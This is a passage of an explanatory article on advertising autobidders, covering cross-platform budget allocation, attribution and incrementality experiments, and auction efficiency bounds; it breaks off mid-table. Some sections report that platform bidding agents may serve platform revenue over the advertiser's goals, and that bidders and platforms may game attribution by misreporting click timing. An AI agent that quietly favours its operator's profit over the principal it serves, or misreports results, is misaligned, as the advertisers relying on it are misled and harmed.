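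First-price auctions need a lower bid multiplier than second-price auctions, because raising a bid in a first-price auction also raises what the firm pays for the slots it was already winning. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues show that the marginal cost in a first-price auction is m + V/V′, where m is the multiplier, V is the value won at that multiplier and V′ is the rate at which V rises with m. If V rises in proportion to m, V/V′ equals m, so the marginal cost is 2m. A firm that wants its last sale to cost $50 on every platform should then use a multiplier of $50 in second-price auctions and $25 in first-price ones.

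A single campaign can bid in both first-price and second-price auctions. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) notes that Meta and LinkedIn let advertisers extend a campaign to other companies' sites and apps. Auctions for those outside placements are more likely to be first-price, whereas the platform's own may be second-price or generalised second-price.

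A firm needs an experiment to find its marginal returns, because a report on last month's spending gives only the average. In August, Ervin (2026) announced in *Make AI Max work for your business* that Google would let advertisers try different budgets and return targets across several Search campaigns in a single A/B test. The test covers only Google spending, so the firm would need a comparable one on Meta before it could apply the rule to both platforms.

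### Learning the budgets by trial and error

Deng and colleagues also propose an algorithm for finding the budgets. The advertiser sees how many conversions each platform delivered with the budget it actually had, and never what another budget would have brought. The algorithm is called SGD-UCB because it combines *stochastic gradient descent*, which makes small corrections after each noisy result, with *upper confidence bounds*, which favour options that have had few trials. It runs for T periods of, say, an hour or a day:

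1. Draw up a grid of possible budgets, for instance every $100 from zero to the total.
2. Try each amount once on every platform.
3. For each platform and amount, take the average number of conversions so far and add a bonus of √(2 log T / N), where N is the number of trials. The bonus shrinks as trials accumulate.
4. On each platform, choose the amount a with the highest value of average + bonus − p · a, where p = (λγ + μ)/(1 + λ).
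5. Look at the totals. If spending went over the budget, raise μ. If conversions fell short of the target, raise λ. If there was room to spare, lower them.
6. If the running totals come close to breaking a limit for the whole run, switch to a small fixed budget on every platform for the remaining periods.
7. At the end, recommend the average budget used on each platform.

p is the current estimate of how many conversions a dollar must bring to be worth spending. Because p is the same for all platforms, the algorithm moves them toward equal marginal returns. Using one program to adjust both λ and μ also matters. In their survey, Aggarwal and colleagues cite evidence that fully separate controllers for budgets and targets can perform poorly and break their limits, but that a little coordination between them restores most of the performance.

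The average amount on the grid is half the total budget, so the trial round in step 2 costs one and a half times the budget per period with three platforms and five times with ten. The algorithm has to spend less later to make up the excess, so a firm with a strict daily limit couldn't use it in this form.

For large T, the recommended budgets produce fewer conversions per period than the best possible budgets, with a guaranteed error of order T^(−1/3). Halving that error takes eight times as many periods. The cube root comes partly from the grid, because a finer grid is more likely to include amounts close to the best ones but leaves fewer trials for each. The proof assumes that every platform spends its whole budget, that values and prices come from the same distribution in every period, and that extra money buys progressively worse slots. Deng and colleagues note that generalised second-price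 auctions may not satisfy the last condition.

A simulation tested the algorithm on ten platforms, each with 100 auctions per period. Costs were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The value of a slot ranged from 0 to 1 on five ordinary platforms and from 0 to 2 on five lucrative ones. The total budget was 10 per period and the return target was 1.3. After 200 periods, or a little over eight days if a period is an hour, the learned budgets achieved more than 91% of the best possible conversions.

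An even split would do better, which makes this result less impressive. With these distributions, a platform's conversions grow roughly with the square root of its budget, and a lucrative platform brings twice as many as an ordinary one for the same money. In convenient units, a budget of 1 on each of the five ordinary and five lucrative platforms yields 5 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 15. The best split is 0.4 on each ordinary platform and 1.6 on each lucrative one, which yields about 15.8. It gives the lucrative platforms 80% of the money, the same share that Deng and colleagues report. The even split gets about 95% of the best result without learning anything. Deng and colleagues compare their algorithm only with the optimum, so the simulation shows that it can learn reasonable budgets but not that it is worth using. The case for it would be stronger if the platforms differed more.

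### Whether the platform's agent serves the advertiser

All of this assumes that each autobidder gets as many conversions as its settings allow. Google's decision in August 2026 to move budget-limited campaigns back toward their stated targets put that assumption in doubt. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target cost of $10 per conversion that has been achieving $5.

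Suppose the campaign has a budget of $1,000 a day and used to get 200 conversions a day, at $5 each. At $10 each, it would get 100. In Deng and colleagues' model, a target is only the minimum acceptable return, so an autobidder that could buy 200 conversions within the budget would never stop at 100.

Google says it made the change to improve predictability. When a campaign was beating its target because of a tight budget, raising the budget could have surprising effects. Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns* gives an example from the advertising specialist Aaron Levy. A campaign has a target of $12 per conversion but actually pays $8, and if its owner doubled the budget, the cost might jump to $16. Google also points out that the change doesn't directly increase spending. That is correct for a campaign that was already using its whole budget,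 but if each conversion costs more, the same spending buys fewer conversions.

Google Ads liaison Ginny Marvin says the bidding system is supposed to find as many conversions as possible and keep their average cost equal to the target, in a comment reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Makes Changes To Bidding For Campaigns Limited By Budget* (2026). When the budget is tight and cheaper conversions are available, it can't do both.

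Advertisers can instead use "Maximize conversions", a setting with a budget and no target, which Marvin says is meant for fixed budgets. Deng and colleagues prove that this option is sufficient, so their advice has become more useful since the change. A firm that used to enter a loose target as a precaution, and relied on the budget to make the autobidder selective, now has a reason to remove the target or tighten it. The software vendor Optmyzr says that losing the combination of a loose target and a limiting budget harms advertisers, and notes that Google hasn't published exactly how the new bidding works.

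Critics disagree about how much this reveals about Google's motives. Kirk Williams, quoted by Search Engine Journal, asked why the system should stop looking for the best auctions just because the budget is limited. Mike Ryan replied that the old system had been too cautious, returning to the safest auctions when others would also have met the target. Exploring those other auctions might be worth a temporary loss if some turned out to be cheap, but that wouldn't explain why the average cost would stay near the target once the system had found the cheap ones.

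The broader objection comes from Toni Poulain, an executive at the agency Goodway Group. Poulain, in *Google’s Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem*, argues that a target is now a price the advertiser has agreed to pay. Google runs the marketplace, the bidding and the measurement, and earns more when advertisers spend more, so Poulain sees no reason to expect its software to favour the advertiser when their interests diverge. (Poulain's employer sells the independent oversight that the article recommends.)

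Google has a conflict of interest, but its gain from this change is indirect. In the example, the campaign's owner pays Google $1,000 a day with or without the change. Google earns more if the owner raises the budget to win back the lost conversions, or if the campaign's higher bids push up the prices that other advertisers pay. Google can therefore profit from a change that leaves an inattentive customer worse off, though this doesn't show that it made the change for the money.

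Early results looked bad for advertisers. Amsive's *Google Changed the Rules on tCPA and tROAS* (2026) compares the first week with the average of the previous three weeks, across hundreds of campaigns the agency could access. Spending and clicks on search campaigns were nearly flat, but the share of clicks that led to a conversion fell by 15%, and the cost per conversion rose by 21%. Campaigns with a target cost stayed close to their earlier results. In a smaller group with a target return, the return fell by 32%.

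It is unclear from these figures how much of the damage the new bidding caused. Campaigns with money to spare also paid more per conversion, although Google says the change doesn't apply to them. Rivals' new bids or something unrelated that week may have raised their costs. Some customers also buy days after clicking, so a one-week count can miss their purchases. Later data may not settle the matter either. According to PPC Land's *Google today forces overperforming CPAs up across 5 campaign types* (2026), Google planned to introduce the change over several weeks and scheduled two other changes to its campaigns for September.

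*PlatformBid* (2026), a test environment for bidding algorithms, explicitly adds the platform's goals to the advertiser's usual budget and performance limits. For example, it can require that the platform's total revenue not fall below what it would be under an existing bidding strategy. An autobidder under that condition may have to pass up a cheaper set of conversions. Such an autobidder wouldn't meet the assumption behind the budget theorem, though the paper isn't evidence that any particular company bids this way.

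Deng and colleagues simulated autobidders that perform badly. In the worst case, every platform delivered only 20% of the conversions it could have. The algorithm still divided the money well, since the budgets it learned would have achieved over 92% of the optimum if the autobidders had then worked perfectly. But the advertiser in that simulation would actually receive only about 18% of the achievable conversions, and no division of the budget could fix that.

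An advertiser can respond to a poor autobidder by moving its money to another platform. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues show why this threat matters, using a model where everyone knows how much each slot is worth to each advertiser. If advertisers must use the same bid multiplier everywhere, every platform chooses first-price auctions, and together the platforms collect all that the advertisers are willing to pay. If advertisers can adjust their bids separately on each platform, a platform may earn more with second-price auctions, because first-price auctions would push too much of the bidding to other platforms.

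The platform might not notice this in a short test. When it switches to first-price auctions, the autobidders keep using the old targets at first, and revenue stays the same or rises. Advertisers then notice they are getting less value, so they lower their targets there and raise them on cheaper platforms. The platform's revenue can end up lower than before the switch. This restrains the platform only if advertisers compare platforms and act on the difference, which is harder if they can't trust the figures.

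### Reported sales and sales that depend on each other

SGD-UCB treats each platform's conversion count as correct. Suppose the search platform reports two sales for every one it brings. Its steps in the shoe firm's table then become 80, 20 and 10 instead of 40, 10 and 5, and an even split of the $2,000 looks best. The platforms report 138 sales in total, but the firm gets 88, six fewer than it could have had. If both platforms exaggerated by the same percentage, the best division of a fixed budget wouldn't change, but the firm would think it was meeting its return target when it might not be.

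An accurate conversion count can still mislead an advertiser. Amsive warns that a completed form, an appointment and a purchase can all count as conversions even though they are worth very different amounts to the business. It advises advertisers to check the platform's figures against results such as completed bookings and revenue. Advertisers also have to avoid counting a sale twice when two platforms report it.

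The model also assumes that spending on one platform has no effect on sales from another. Amsive describes a common exception, in which social and video ads interest people who later search. Suppose the sixth $500 spent on social brings 13 sales, but three of those customers buy through a search ad. The social report shows only 10, so that $500 looks no better than the second $500 spent on search. If the firm cuts social spending, its search sales fall too. SGD-UCB would record that fall as a worse result for the search budget, because it keeps a separate average for each platform.

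A company that runs several advertising channels itself has more options. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Cross-channel Bidding* (2024) describes a system at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company, where several channels share one budget. The channel that receives the first ad request bids first and can spend the shared money before the others bid. Giving each channel its own budget would prevent this, but the right amount varies with the channel and with customer traffic during the day.

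In one of the paper's examples, bidder A can win on both channels but earns far more on the first. Bidder B can win on the second channel only if A stays out. A should therefore bid on the first channel and leave the second to B, but this can't be determined from either channel's auctions alone. Meituan can train its bidding agents on information from all its channels, but the shoe firm can't do the same across Google, Meta and Amazon because no single program receives the ad requests of all three.

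## Several agents claiming credit for the same sale

Agents can work against their owner even when they share no budget and never bid in the same auction, because they may count the same sales. Suppose the shoe firm advertises a cheap pair of sandals through a social agent and a search agent, each on its own platform, with a target of $12 per sale and no fixed budget. In one week each agent spends $600, and the firm sells 100 pairs. Seventy buyers clicked on a social ad and 60 on a search ad, so 30 clicked on both. The social platform reports 70 sales at $8.57 each, and the search platform reports 60 at $10. Both agents are beating their target, so both raise their bids.

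But 40 of the 100 buyers would have bought the sandals without any advertising. Advertising caused the other 60 purchases, which are called *incremental sales*. The firm spent $1,200 on advertising, or $20 per incremental sale, so both agents should bid less.

The fault lies in *attribution*, the rule that assigns a sale to an advertisement, and double counting is only part of that fault. If the firm assigned each sale exactly once, the average reported cost would be $1,200/100, or $12, and the agents together would appear to be exactly on target.

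### What each rule rewards

Suppose the 30 customers who clicked on both ads clicked on the social one first. The firm could divide the sales in several ways:

| Rule | Social: sales, cost | Search: sales, cost | Effect of a $12 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each platform counts every buyer who clicked | 70, $8.57 | 60, $10.00 | Both bid more |
| Last click | 40, $15.00 | 60, $10.00 | Social bids less, search more |
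| Equal shares | 55, $10.91 | 45, $13.33 | Social bids more, search less |

*Last-click* attribution credits the whole sale to the last ad the customer clicked. An agent judged this way does well by reaching people just before they buy. *Last-touch* attribution is broader and can also credit ads the customer only saw. According to *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), it encourages bidders to spend on people who have already shown interest in a product and to neglect new customers. A bidder can also game the rule by showing very cheap ads to as many people as possible, hoping that some are about to buy.

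Last-touch attribution can also mislead an agent during training. *Fixed point label attribution for real-time bidding* (2020) describes bidders that learn the value of an ad from past sales, giving all the credit for each sale to the last ad shown. Such a bidder learns to undervalue the early ads that made people interested, so it buys fewer of them. Sales then fall, and the bidder receives less credit.

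Platforms also have a reason to misreport when a click happened. *Beyond Last-Click* (An, Qi and colleagues, 2025) analyses platforms that can delay their reports to make a click look more recent. A platform that waits too long misses the sale and gets no credit. With two identical platforms, last-click attribution may identify the true last click only 34% of the time in the worst case. The paper's alternative raises this to 75% by basing each platform's credit on the other platforms' reports, so that a platform gains nothing by delaying its own. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that any platform delays its reports. Even a perfect record of the last click wouldn't show whether the ad caused the sale.

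*Multi-touch* attribution splits the credit for a sale among several ads, either equally or with more for the later ones. It gives the social agent some credit for starting a purchase that search finished. It also gives an agent a reason to show one more cheap ad to somebody who is already likely to buy, since that earns a share of the credit. *Attribution Modeling Increases Efficiency of Bidding in Display Advertising* (2017) proposes a bidder that sharply lowers its bids right after a click, when ordinary bidders tend to raise theirs. The rationale is that the platform already has a good chance of getting the credit, and another ad probably won't make the customer more likely to buy.

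The *Shapley value*, from the theory of how to divide the gains from cooperation, credits each of two agents with the average of what it adds when it runs alone and what it adds when the other is already running. The firm has to estimate what each agent would have sold alone. If it uses the 40 buyers who clicked only on social ads and the 30 who clicked only on search ads, social gets (40 + 70)/2 = 55 sales and search gets 45, the same as with equal shares. More elaborate estimates can give other answers.

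### Why dividing the sales can't reveal their cause

A second firm could have the same clicks, sales and spending, but customers who would have bought nothing without advertising. All 100 of its sales would be incremental, compared with 60 at the first firm. A rule that uses only these records must give both firms the same credits, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. Better machine learning doesn't solve this problem. Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution*, cite a study of almost 2,000 Meta campaigns in which sophisticated models without experimental data misjudged the effects of ads by 488% to 948%.

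Attribution can also give an ad too little credit. In *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal*, Konitzer (2026) considers people who discover a product on a social network but buy it on a marketplace they trust more. If 30% of the buyers do this and the marketplace shares no data, the network gets credit for only 70% of the sales it caused. The firm may cut its spending there by much more than 30%. If sales grow with the square root of spending and the firm spends until the reported marginal return falls to a fixed threshold, it will spend only 0.7², or 49%, of the best amount. No rule for sharing credit among visible clicks can fix this, because the marketplace sales are missing from the records.

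A *marketing-mix model*, which compares total sales with spending on each channel over time, does include those sales. But spending on marketplace ads tends to rise when more people arrive wanting to buy, so the model may credit the marketplace with demand that the social network created. (Konitzer works for GrowthLoop, which runs the kind of experiment that the paper recommends.)

### Credits that must add up to total sales

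Even if nobody would buy without an ad, a rule that divides credit for all the sales among the agents can lead them to spend too much. Suppose two ads run on different platforms, and either one alone would persuade 10% of the people who see it, while both together persuade 15%. If each sale brings $100 of profit before advertising costs, one ad is worth $10 per person and two are worth $15. Removing either ad would lose only $5, because the other would still bring in $10. The ads' separate contributions therefore add up to $10, but the credits have to add up to $15, so at least one agent must get more credit than its ad adds.

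Berman (2018), in *Beyond the Last Touch*, shows that agents claiming credit for the same sale face a problem the economist Bengt Holmström described in 1982. If a team divides exactly what it produces among its members, the shares can't give every member the right incentive. In Berman's model, one advertiser buys ads from two publishers in second-price auctions and faces a different rival at each. The advertiser chooses each bid to maximise the profit credited to that publisher, as two agents with separate metrics would.

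In the example above, last-touch credits the first ad with the $10 from customers who buy before they see the second ad, and the second ad with the other $5. If the first ad costs $8 and the second costs $1, both look worthwhile, and the firm makes $15 − $9 = $6. It would make $9 by buying only the second ad. The Shapley value credits each ad with $7.50, so the firm skips the $8 ad and makes $9. But if the first ad cost $7, the firm would buy both and make $7 instead of $9.

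When a second ad adds less than the first, Berman finds that last-touch attribution makes the advertiser buy too many ads. Last-touch is never more profitable than both the Shapley value and no attribution. The Shapley value is the most profitable of the three if one publisher reaches few enough customers.

In Berman's model, last-touch attribution favours the publisher that customers visit first. Customers can buy straight after the first ad, so the second ad can add less. Critics of last-touch usually say that it favours the last publisher, which gets the credit if customers wait until they have seen several ads before buying.

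In the model, each method earns more than 85% of the profit possible with full information, even in the worst case. But the published model has no customers who would buy without ads, so this figure leaves out the sandal firm's main problem. An earlier version of Berman's paper includes such customers and shows how publishers can profit from them. Berman proposes there that the advertiser require each publisher to prove its effectiveness with an experiment. Combining experiments with the Shapley value then beats last-touch, even though the experiments cost some revenue.

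### What happened when eBay switched off its ads

eBay ran the best-known early experiments. In March 2012, the company stopped buying ads for searches containing its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but kept them on Google for comparison. Clicks on free links to eBay replaced 99.5% of the lost ad clicks. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that the brand ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

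eBay tested its Google ads on searches that didn't include its name. It switched the ads off in about 30% of US metropolitan areas for roughly two months and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The estimated return on the ads was −63%, though the margin of error reached almost to zero. A conventional statistical analysis that didn't use the experiment had estimated a return above 1,600%. The ads influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on frequent buyers whose purchases the ads didn't change.

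An agent that set its bids using eBay's attributed sales would have tried to buy more of these ads. But eBay was already famous and people could easily find it through free links, so its results don't show that most advertising is equally wasteful. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) found a median cost of $38.16 per incremental customer in experiments on Meta. Whether that is worth paying depends on the business.

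### Larger and more recent experiments

Last-click looks less misleading in a much larger set of tests on Meta. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) uses 2,226 results from experiments that American advertisers ran between November 2019 and March 2020. An experiment that measured both page views and purchases counts as two results. On average, last-click overstated incremental conversions per dollar by 33%.

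The error varied so much between campaigns that last-click explained only 19% of the variation in their true effects. A model trained on the experiments explained 88%. Last-click counts were among its most useful inputs, so they do carry information about what the ads caused, but interpreting them takes experiments. The model improved decisions less. When Gordon and colleagues simulated a manager deciding whether a campaign had been worthwhile, last-click led to a different decision than the experiment in 12–20% of cases, and their model did in 8–12%.

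The shoe firm couldn't build such a model alone. A model trained on 50 experimental results explained only 37% of the variation. Meta or Amazon has enough experiments to build one, but then the company selling the ads would also be estimating how well they work.

TikTok found larger errors in the advertising it buys to attract new users. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets. In the paper's eight detailed results, attribution credited ads with 2.8 to 4.3 times as many new users as the ads brought in. TikTok probably attracts many users without advertising, which would help explain why its error was much larger than the average on Meta.

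### Bidding on incremental value

An agent could bid on the difference an ad makes instead of the sales that follow it. Lewis and Wong (2022), in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, give the basic rule, which is to bid no more than

(increase in the chance of a sale) × (profit per sale)

Suppose a sale brings the shoe firm $50 before advertising costs, and its agent can show an ad to one of two people:

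| | Chance without the ad | Chance with the ad | Bid on expected sales | Bid on incremental sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customer | 10% | 11% | $5.50 | $0.50 |
| Newcomer | 1% | 4% | $2.00 | $1.50 |

An agent that counts every sale bids almost three times as much for the regular customer as for the newcomer, although the ad does more to persuade the newcomer. Just as an ad's effect can be measured by comparing sales with and without it, difference rewards measure the effect of any agent's action by comparing the overall objective with and without that action.

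A simpler correction is to scale down the reported sales. If an experiment showed that the platforms report 130 sales for every 60 incremental ones, the sandal firm could lower the target it enters from $12 to 12 × 60/130, or about $5.54. Both agents would bid less, but they would still favour the regular customer over the newcomer. They might even concentrate on regular customers to meet the tougher target, and the correction would then soon be out of date.

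Companies that bid for advertisers may have little reason to change their metric. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) notes that the usual billing rules give these companies no incentive to pursue incremental effects. A company that pursued them anyway could report fewer sales than its competitors even if it caused more.

Meta offers a setting called Incremental Attribution, which Gordon and colleagues describe as using methods similar to theirs. The setting probably affects who sees the ads as well as how Meta counts the sales, according to Haus's *Meta is changing its attribution settings*. In experiments that ended by June 2025, advertisers who used it got 0.80 times the incremental return of the standard setting, with an 80% interval of 0.58 to 1.10. Haus reported in *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) that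 the ratio over the following year was 1.26, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.43.

This is encouraging evidence that a better metric can improve an agent's purchases, though Haus sells such experiments. Companies that sold only directly to consumers had a ratio of 1.38, compared with 1.02 for those that also used other sales channels. The later tests included more of the direct-only companies, so part of the improvement came from a change in which companies ran the tests.

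### What the experiments cost

To measure incremental sales, a firm has to withhold ads from a *holdout group* of people who would otherwise see them. Suppose the sandal firm plans to advertise to 10,000 people and randomly withholds ads from 1,000 of them. It gives up about 6 of its 60 incremental sales. It can expect 90 sales among the 9,000 who see ads and 4 in the holdout group, but the holdout group could easily produce 2 or 6 by chance, and each of those sales represents ten in the full audience. The 95% interval for incremental sales runs from about 16 to 104, so each could cost anywhere from $75 to less than $12, and the firm couldn't rule out that its agents were meeting their target.

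Withholding ads from half the audience would narrow the range only to 27–93 and lose the firm 30 sales. With 50 times as many people and the original 10% holdout, the cost per incremental sale would be between about $18 and $22. This is why advertising experiments are so large. The median experiment in Gordon and colleagues' data had a 10% holdout, lasted 28 days and included 7.4 million people.

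Many people in a test would not see the ad whichever group they were in, and their purchases add noise. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) describes a method that records when the platform would have shown the ad to someone in the holdout group. The firm can then compare those people with the ones who saw the ad, which gives a more precise result at lower cost.

Test results also arrive too late to guide individual bids. PPC Land describes guidance that tests should run for at least seven days and preferably fourteen, because shorter tests can miss up to 17% of the effect when customers take a long time to buy. TikTok fills the gaps between experiments with daily estimates. Its model uses past tests to estimate how the number of incremental users varies with the season, market conditions and signs of natural growth, then corrects each day's attribution. When Li and colleagues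 checked the estimates against later experiments, the error was 91% smaller than with uncorrected attribution.

After TikTok began using these estimates to guide its spending, the share of credited users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues don't compare this with markets that kept the old method, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

A firm that tests its agents one at a time can also go wrong by acting on all the results at once. Suppose the two ads that bring in $10 each alone and $15 together cost $6 each. A test of either ad, with the other still running, shows that it adds $5, which is less than it costs. If the firm acts on both tests at once, it stops both ads and gives up the $3 profit it was making. It should stop one ad and test the other again, since the remaining ad now brings in $10 for $6.

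## Rival autobidders in one market: lost value and unstable bids

A firm that gives its agents sensible budgets and accurate sales figures still has to bid against other firms. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, cite an estimate that autobidders handle more than 80% of online advertising traffic, so most of its opponents are software too. Nobody owns all of these agents, and their owners want different things. Most of the theory therefore uses *liquid welfare*, the total that the advertisers would be able and willing to pay for the ads they receive:

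LW = min(B₁, V₁/τ₁) + min(B₂, V₂/τ₂) + … + min(Bₙ, Vₙ/τₙ)

For each of the n advertisers, B is the budget, V is the value of the ads it wins, and τ is its return-on-spend target. A firm with a budget of $3,000 that wants $4 of sales per dollar spent would pay up to $2,000 for ads that bring in $8,000. It would pay up to $4,000 for ads that bring in $16,000, but its budget limits the amount it adds to the total to $3,000.

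The seller's revenue can't exceed liquid welfare if every advertiser stays within its limits. Aggarwal and colleagues note in their survey that the two are equal when each advertiser pays as much as its budget or target allows. Liquid welfare leaves out the people who see the ads and gives more weight to firms with more money to spend.

### Buying a slot that a rival needs more

Suppose one firm sells boots, another sells sandals, and two ad slots are for sale in second-price auctions. Slot A appears beside searches for the boot firm's name, and slot B beside searches for "sandals". The values below are the most each firm could pay for that slot alone and still meet its target. Neither firm has a budget limit.

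| | Slot A | Slot B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the boot firm | $1.00 | $0.01 |
| Worth to the sandal firm | $0 | $1.00 |

The boot firm wins slot A for nothing because nobody else wants it. Its target applies to its total spending, so its autobidder can spend up to $1.01 if it wins both slots. With a multiplier of 200, it bids $2 for slot B, beats the sandal firm's bid of $1 and pays $1. It has bought $1.01 of value for $1, which meets its target. The sandal firm can't win slot B without paying $2 for something worth $1. Liquid welfare is $1.01, but it would be $2 if each firm had the slot it values more.

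That better outcome can be an equilibrium too. If the sandal firm bids $3 for slot B and the boot firm bids a cent, the sandal firm wins for a cent and the boot firm can't afford to outbid it. But this equilibrium won't last if the boot firm's autobidder raises its multiplier whenever it has room under its target. Once the boot firm's bid for slot B climbs past $1, the sandal firm pays more than the slot is worth, and its autobidder has to cut its bid until it loses the slot.

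The boot firm's owner may not want this either, because the firm's agent has spent $1 to gain a cent of value. The sandal firm loses 99 cents of profit. The seller earns $1 for a slot that would otherwise have brought in a cent, so in this example the seller would lose money by fixing the problem.

Value can also be lost on a single page of shopping results. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) describes a bidder that uses the value of its one valuable product to pay for showing many nearly worthless ones. On a page with ten slots, that bidder can fill every slot, producing a welfare of about 10, while the best mix of products would produce 19.

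### Why the loss stops at half

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, prove that the price of anarchy in second-price auctions is at most 2, which means that liquid welfare in equilibrium is at least half of what a central planner could achieve, however many firms and slots there are. In the two-slot example, the ratio can be arbitrarily close to 2 if slot B is worth little enough to the boot firm.

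When firms have return targets but no budgets, the best possible allocation is worth at most twice the actual welfare. If a slot went to the wrong firm, the firm that should have won it bid at least what the slot was worth to it, because an autobidder with a return target never gains by bidding less in a second-price auction. The winner therefore paid at least that much. Across all misplaced slots, the value they should have produced is no more than what the winners paid, which is no more than the value the winners received overall. The best possible allocation is worth the value of the correctly placed slots plus the value the misplaced ones should have produced, and neither part can exceed actual welfare.

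*Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that a platform cannot, in general, steer its autobidders toward one of the better equilibria. Assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can tell for every market whether it has an equilibrium even slightly better than the guaranteed half.

In the proof, a high multiplier stands for "true" and a multiplier near 1 for "false". In one part of the construction, several bidders want the same very valuable slot. If two of them had high multipliers, the winner would have to pay far more than its target allows, so at most one can be "true". Linking many such groups turns the search for a good equilibrium into a logic puzzle. Real markets probably don't contain many such puzzles, so a platform may do better in practice than the theorem suggests.

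### How auction format and budgets change the loss

The boot firm could overpay for slot B because it got slot A for free. That can't happen in a first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid. If an autobidder uses one multiplier for all its bids, its total payment is the multiplier times the value it wins. Any multiplier above 1 breaks the target, so every autobidder bids its value and each slot goes to the firm that values it most. The price of anarchy is 1, and the seller collects the entire liquid welfare.

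This depends on the single multiplier. If the boot firm can bid separately for each slot, it bids almost nothing for slot A and spends the saved dollar on slot B. The bound goes back to 2, so better bidding by each agent can lead to a worse total.

Budgets cause a different problem. Suppose the auction is first-price and each firm must use a single multiplier. The boot firm has no budget limit and values slot A at $1.01 and slot B at 2 cents. The sandal firm has a $1 budget and values slot A at $100 and slot B at $1, so its single multiplier makes its bid for slot A 100 times its bid for slot B. To win slot B, it has to bid more than 2 cents there and therefore more than $2 for slot A. It would then win slot A and exceed its budget. It therefore has to bid too low to win either slot, and liquid welfare is $1.03 instead of $2.01. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget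 Constraints* (2023) extends this kind of example to n bidders and shows that the price of anarchy is n.

Recent work gives exact bounds for more kinds of bidder. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues consider first-price auctions where some bidders maximise profit and others maximise value within a target. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) studies bidders that maximise profit within a budget.

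| Auction | Bidders | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Autobidders with targets, budgets or both | 2 |
| First-price | Autobidders with targets, one multiplier each | 1 |
| First-price | Autobidders with targets, any bid for each slot | 2 |
| First-price | Autobidders with targets and budgets, one multiplier each | Number of bidders |
| First-price | Mix of autobidders with targets and profit-maximisers | 2.19 |
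| First-price | Profit-maximisers with budgets, one multiplier each | 2.19 |
| Generalised second-price | Profit-maximisers with budgets that never overbid | 2.58 |

The fourth and sixth rows differ only in what the bidders want, yet one bound grows with the size of the market and the other stays near 2. A profit-maximising firm has a reason to stop bidding when a slot costs too much, while a value-maximising autobidder stops only when it reaches a limit. The last row excludes overbidding, so it is of little use for understanding autobidders, which routinely bid above value.

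A seller that knows roughly what the slots are worth can reduce the loss with reserve prices. For autobidders with targets in first-price auctions, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues find a bound of 2 − q, where q measures how close the reserve prices come to the most anyone would pay. If the reserve prices reach at least 80% of that amount, the bound falls to 1.2. Platforms already predict clicks and sales for their autobidders, so some may have good enough estimates to set such reserve prices.

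Advertisers can also change the budgets they enter in response to their rivals. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, model this as a game between advertisers on top of the game their autobidders play in first-price auctions. When no advertiser can gain by changing its settings, liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible, or at least a quarter if advertisers choose their settings partly at random.

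When advertisers can enter only a maximum bid, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to their number. A budget protects an advertiser from unexpectedly high spending, but it can be an expensive way to compete. If two advertisers enter only budgets and want the same kind of slot, they divide the supply in proportion to those budgets. An advertiser whose rival spends $1 can win 90% of the slots for $9, but needs $99 to win 99%.

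### Channels that set their prices separately

Sellers can also interfere with each other, even when they belong to the same company. An advertiser may use one campaign to buy ads on several of a platform's channels, such as its search pages, video site and maps. Aggarwal, Perlroth and Zhao (2023), in *Multi-Channel Auction Design in the Autobidding World*, study how much revenue the platform loses if each channel sets its reserve price to maximise its own revenue, instead of the channels setting prices jointly.

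The channels affect one another through the advertiser's target. Suppose an advertiser will pay an average of $30 per sale, and two channels have ads to sell:

| | Video | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Sales available | 10 | 1,000 |
| Lowest price per sale | None | $30.30 |

The platform owns the video pages and can charge any price for them. Outside publishers own the display pages and have set a floor of $30.30 per sale. If the video ads are free, the advertiser has $300 of room under its target, just enough to cover the extra 30 cents on each of the 1,000 display sales. It buys everything for $30,300, an average of $30 per sale.

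But the video channel earns nothing from this. If it sets its own price, it charges $30 per sale and earns $300. The advertiser then can't buy any display ads, and total revenue falls from $30,300 to $300. Like a driver on Pigou's narrow road, the video channel counts its own gain and ignores a much larger loss to others. With 10,000 display sales and a floor of $30.03, joint pricing would earn 1,001 times as much as separate pricing. The ratio therefore has no upper limit, and a floor on one channel is enough to cause this.

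Without the floor, the display channel could protect itself by lowering its price to $30. Aggarwal, Perlroth and Zhao show that the worst loss is then a factor of order log η. For advertisers with target costs, η is the highest target divided by the lowest. A similar ratio applies to advertisers with budgets. The factor doesn't depend on the number of channels or bidders.

The logarithm appears because each channel in the model sets a single reserve price per unit of value, which has to suit advertisers with very different limits. Take four advertisers that don't compete for the same slots:

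| Most the advertiser will pay per sale | $1 | $2 | $4 | $8 |
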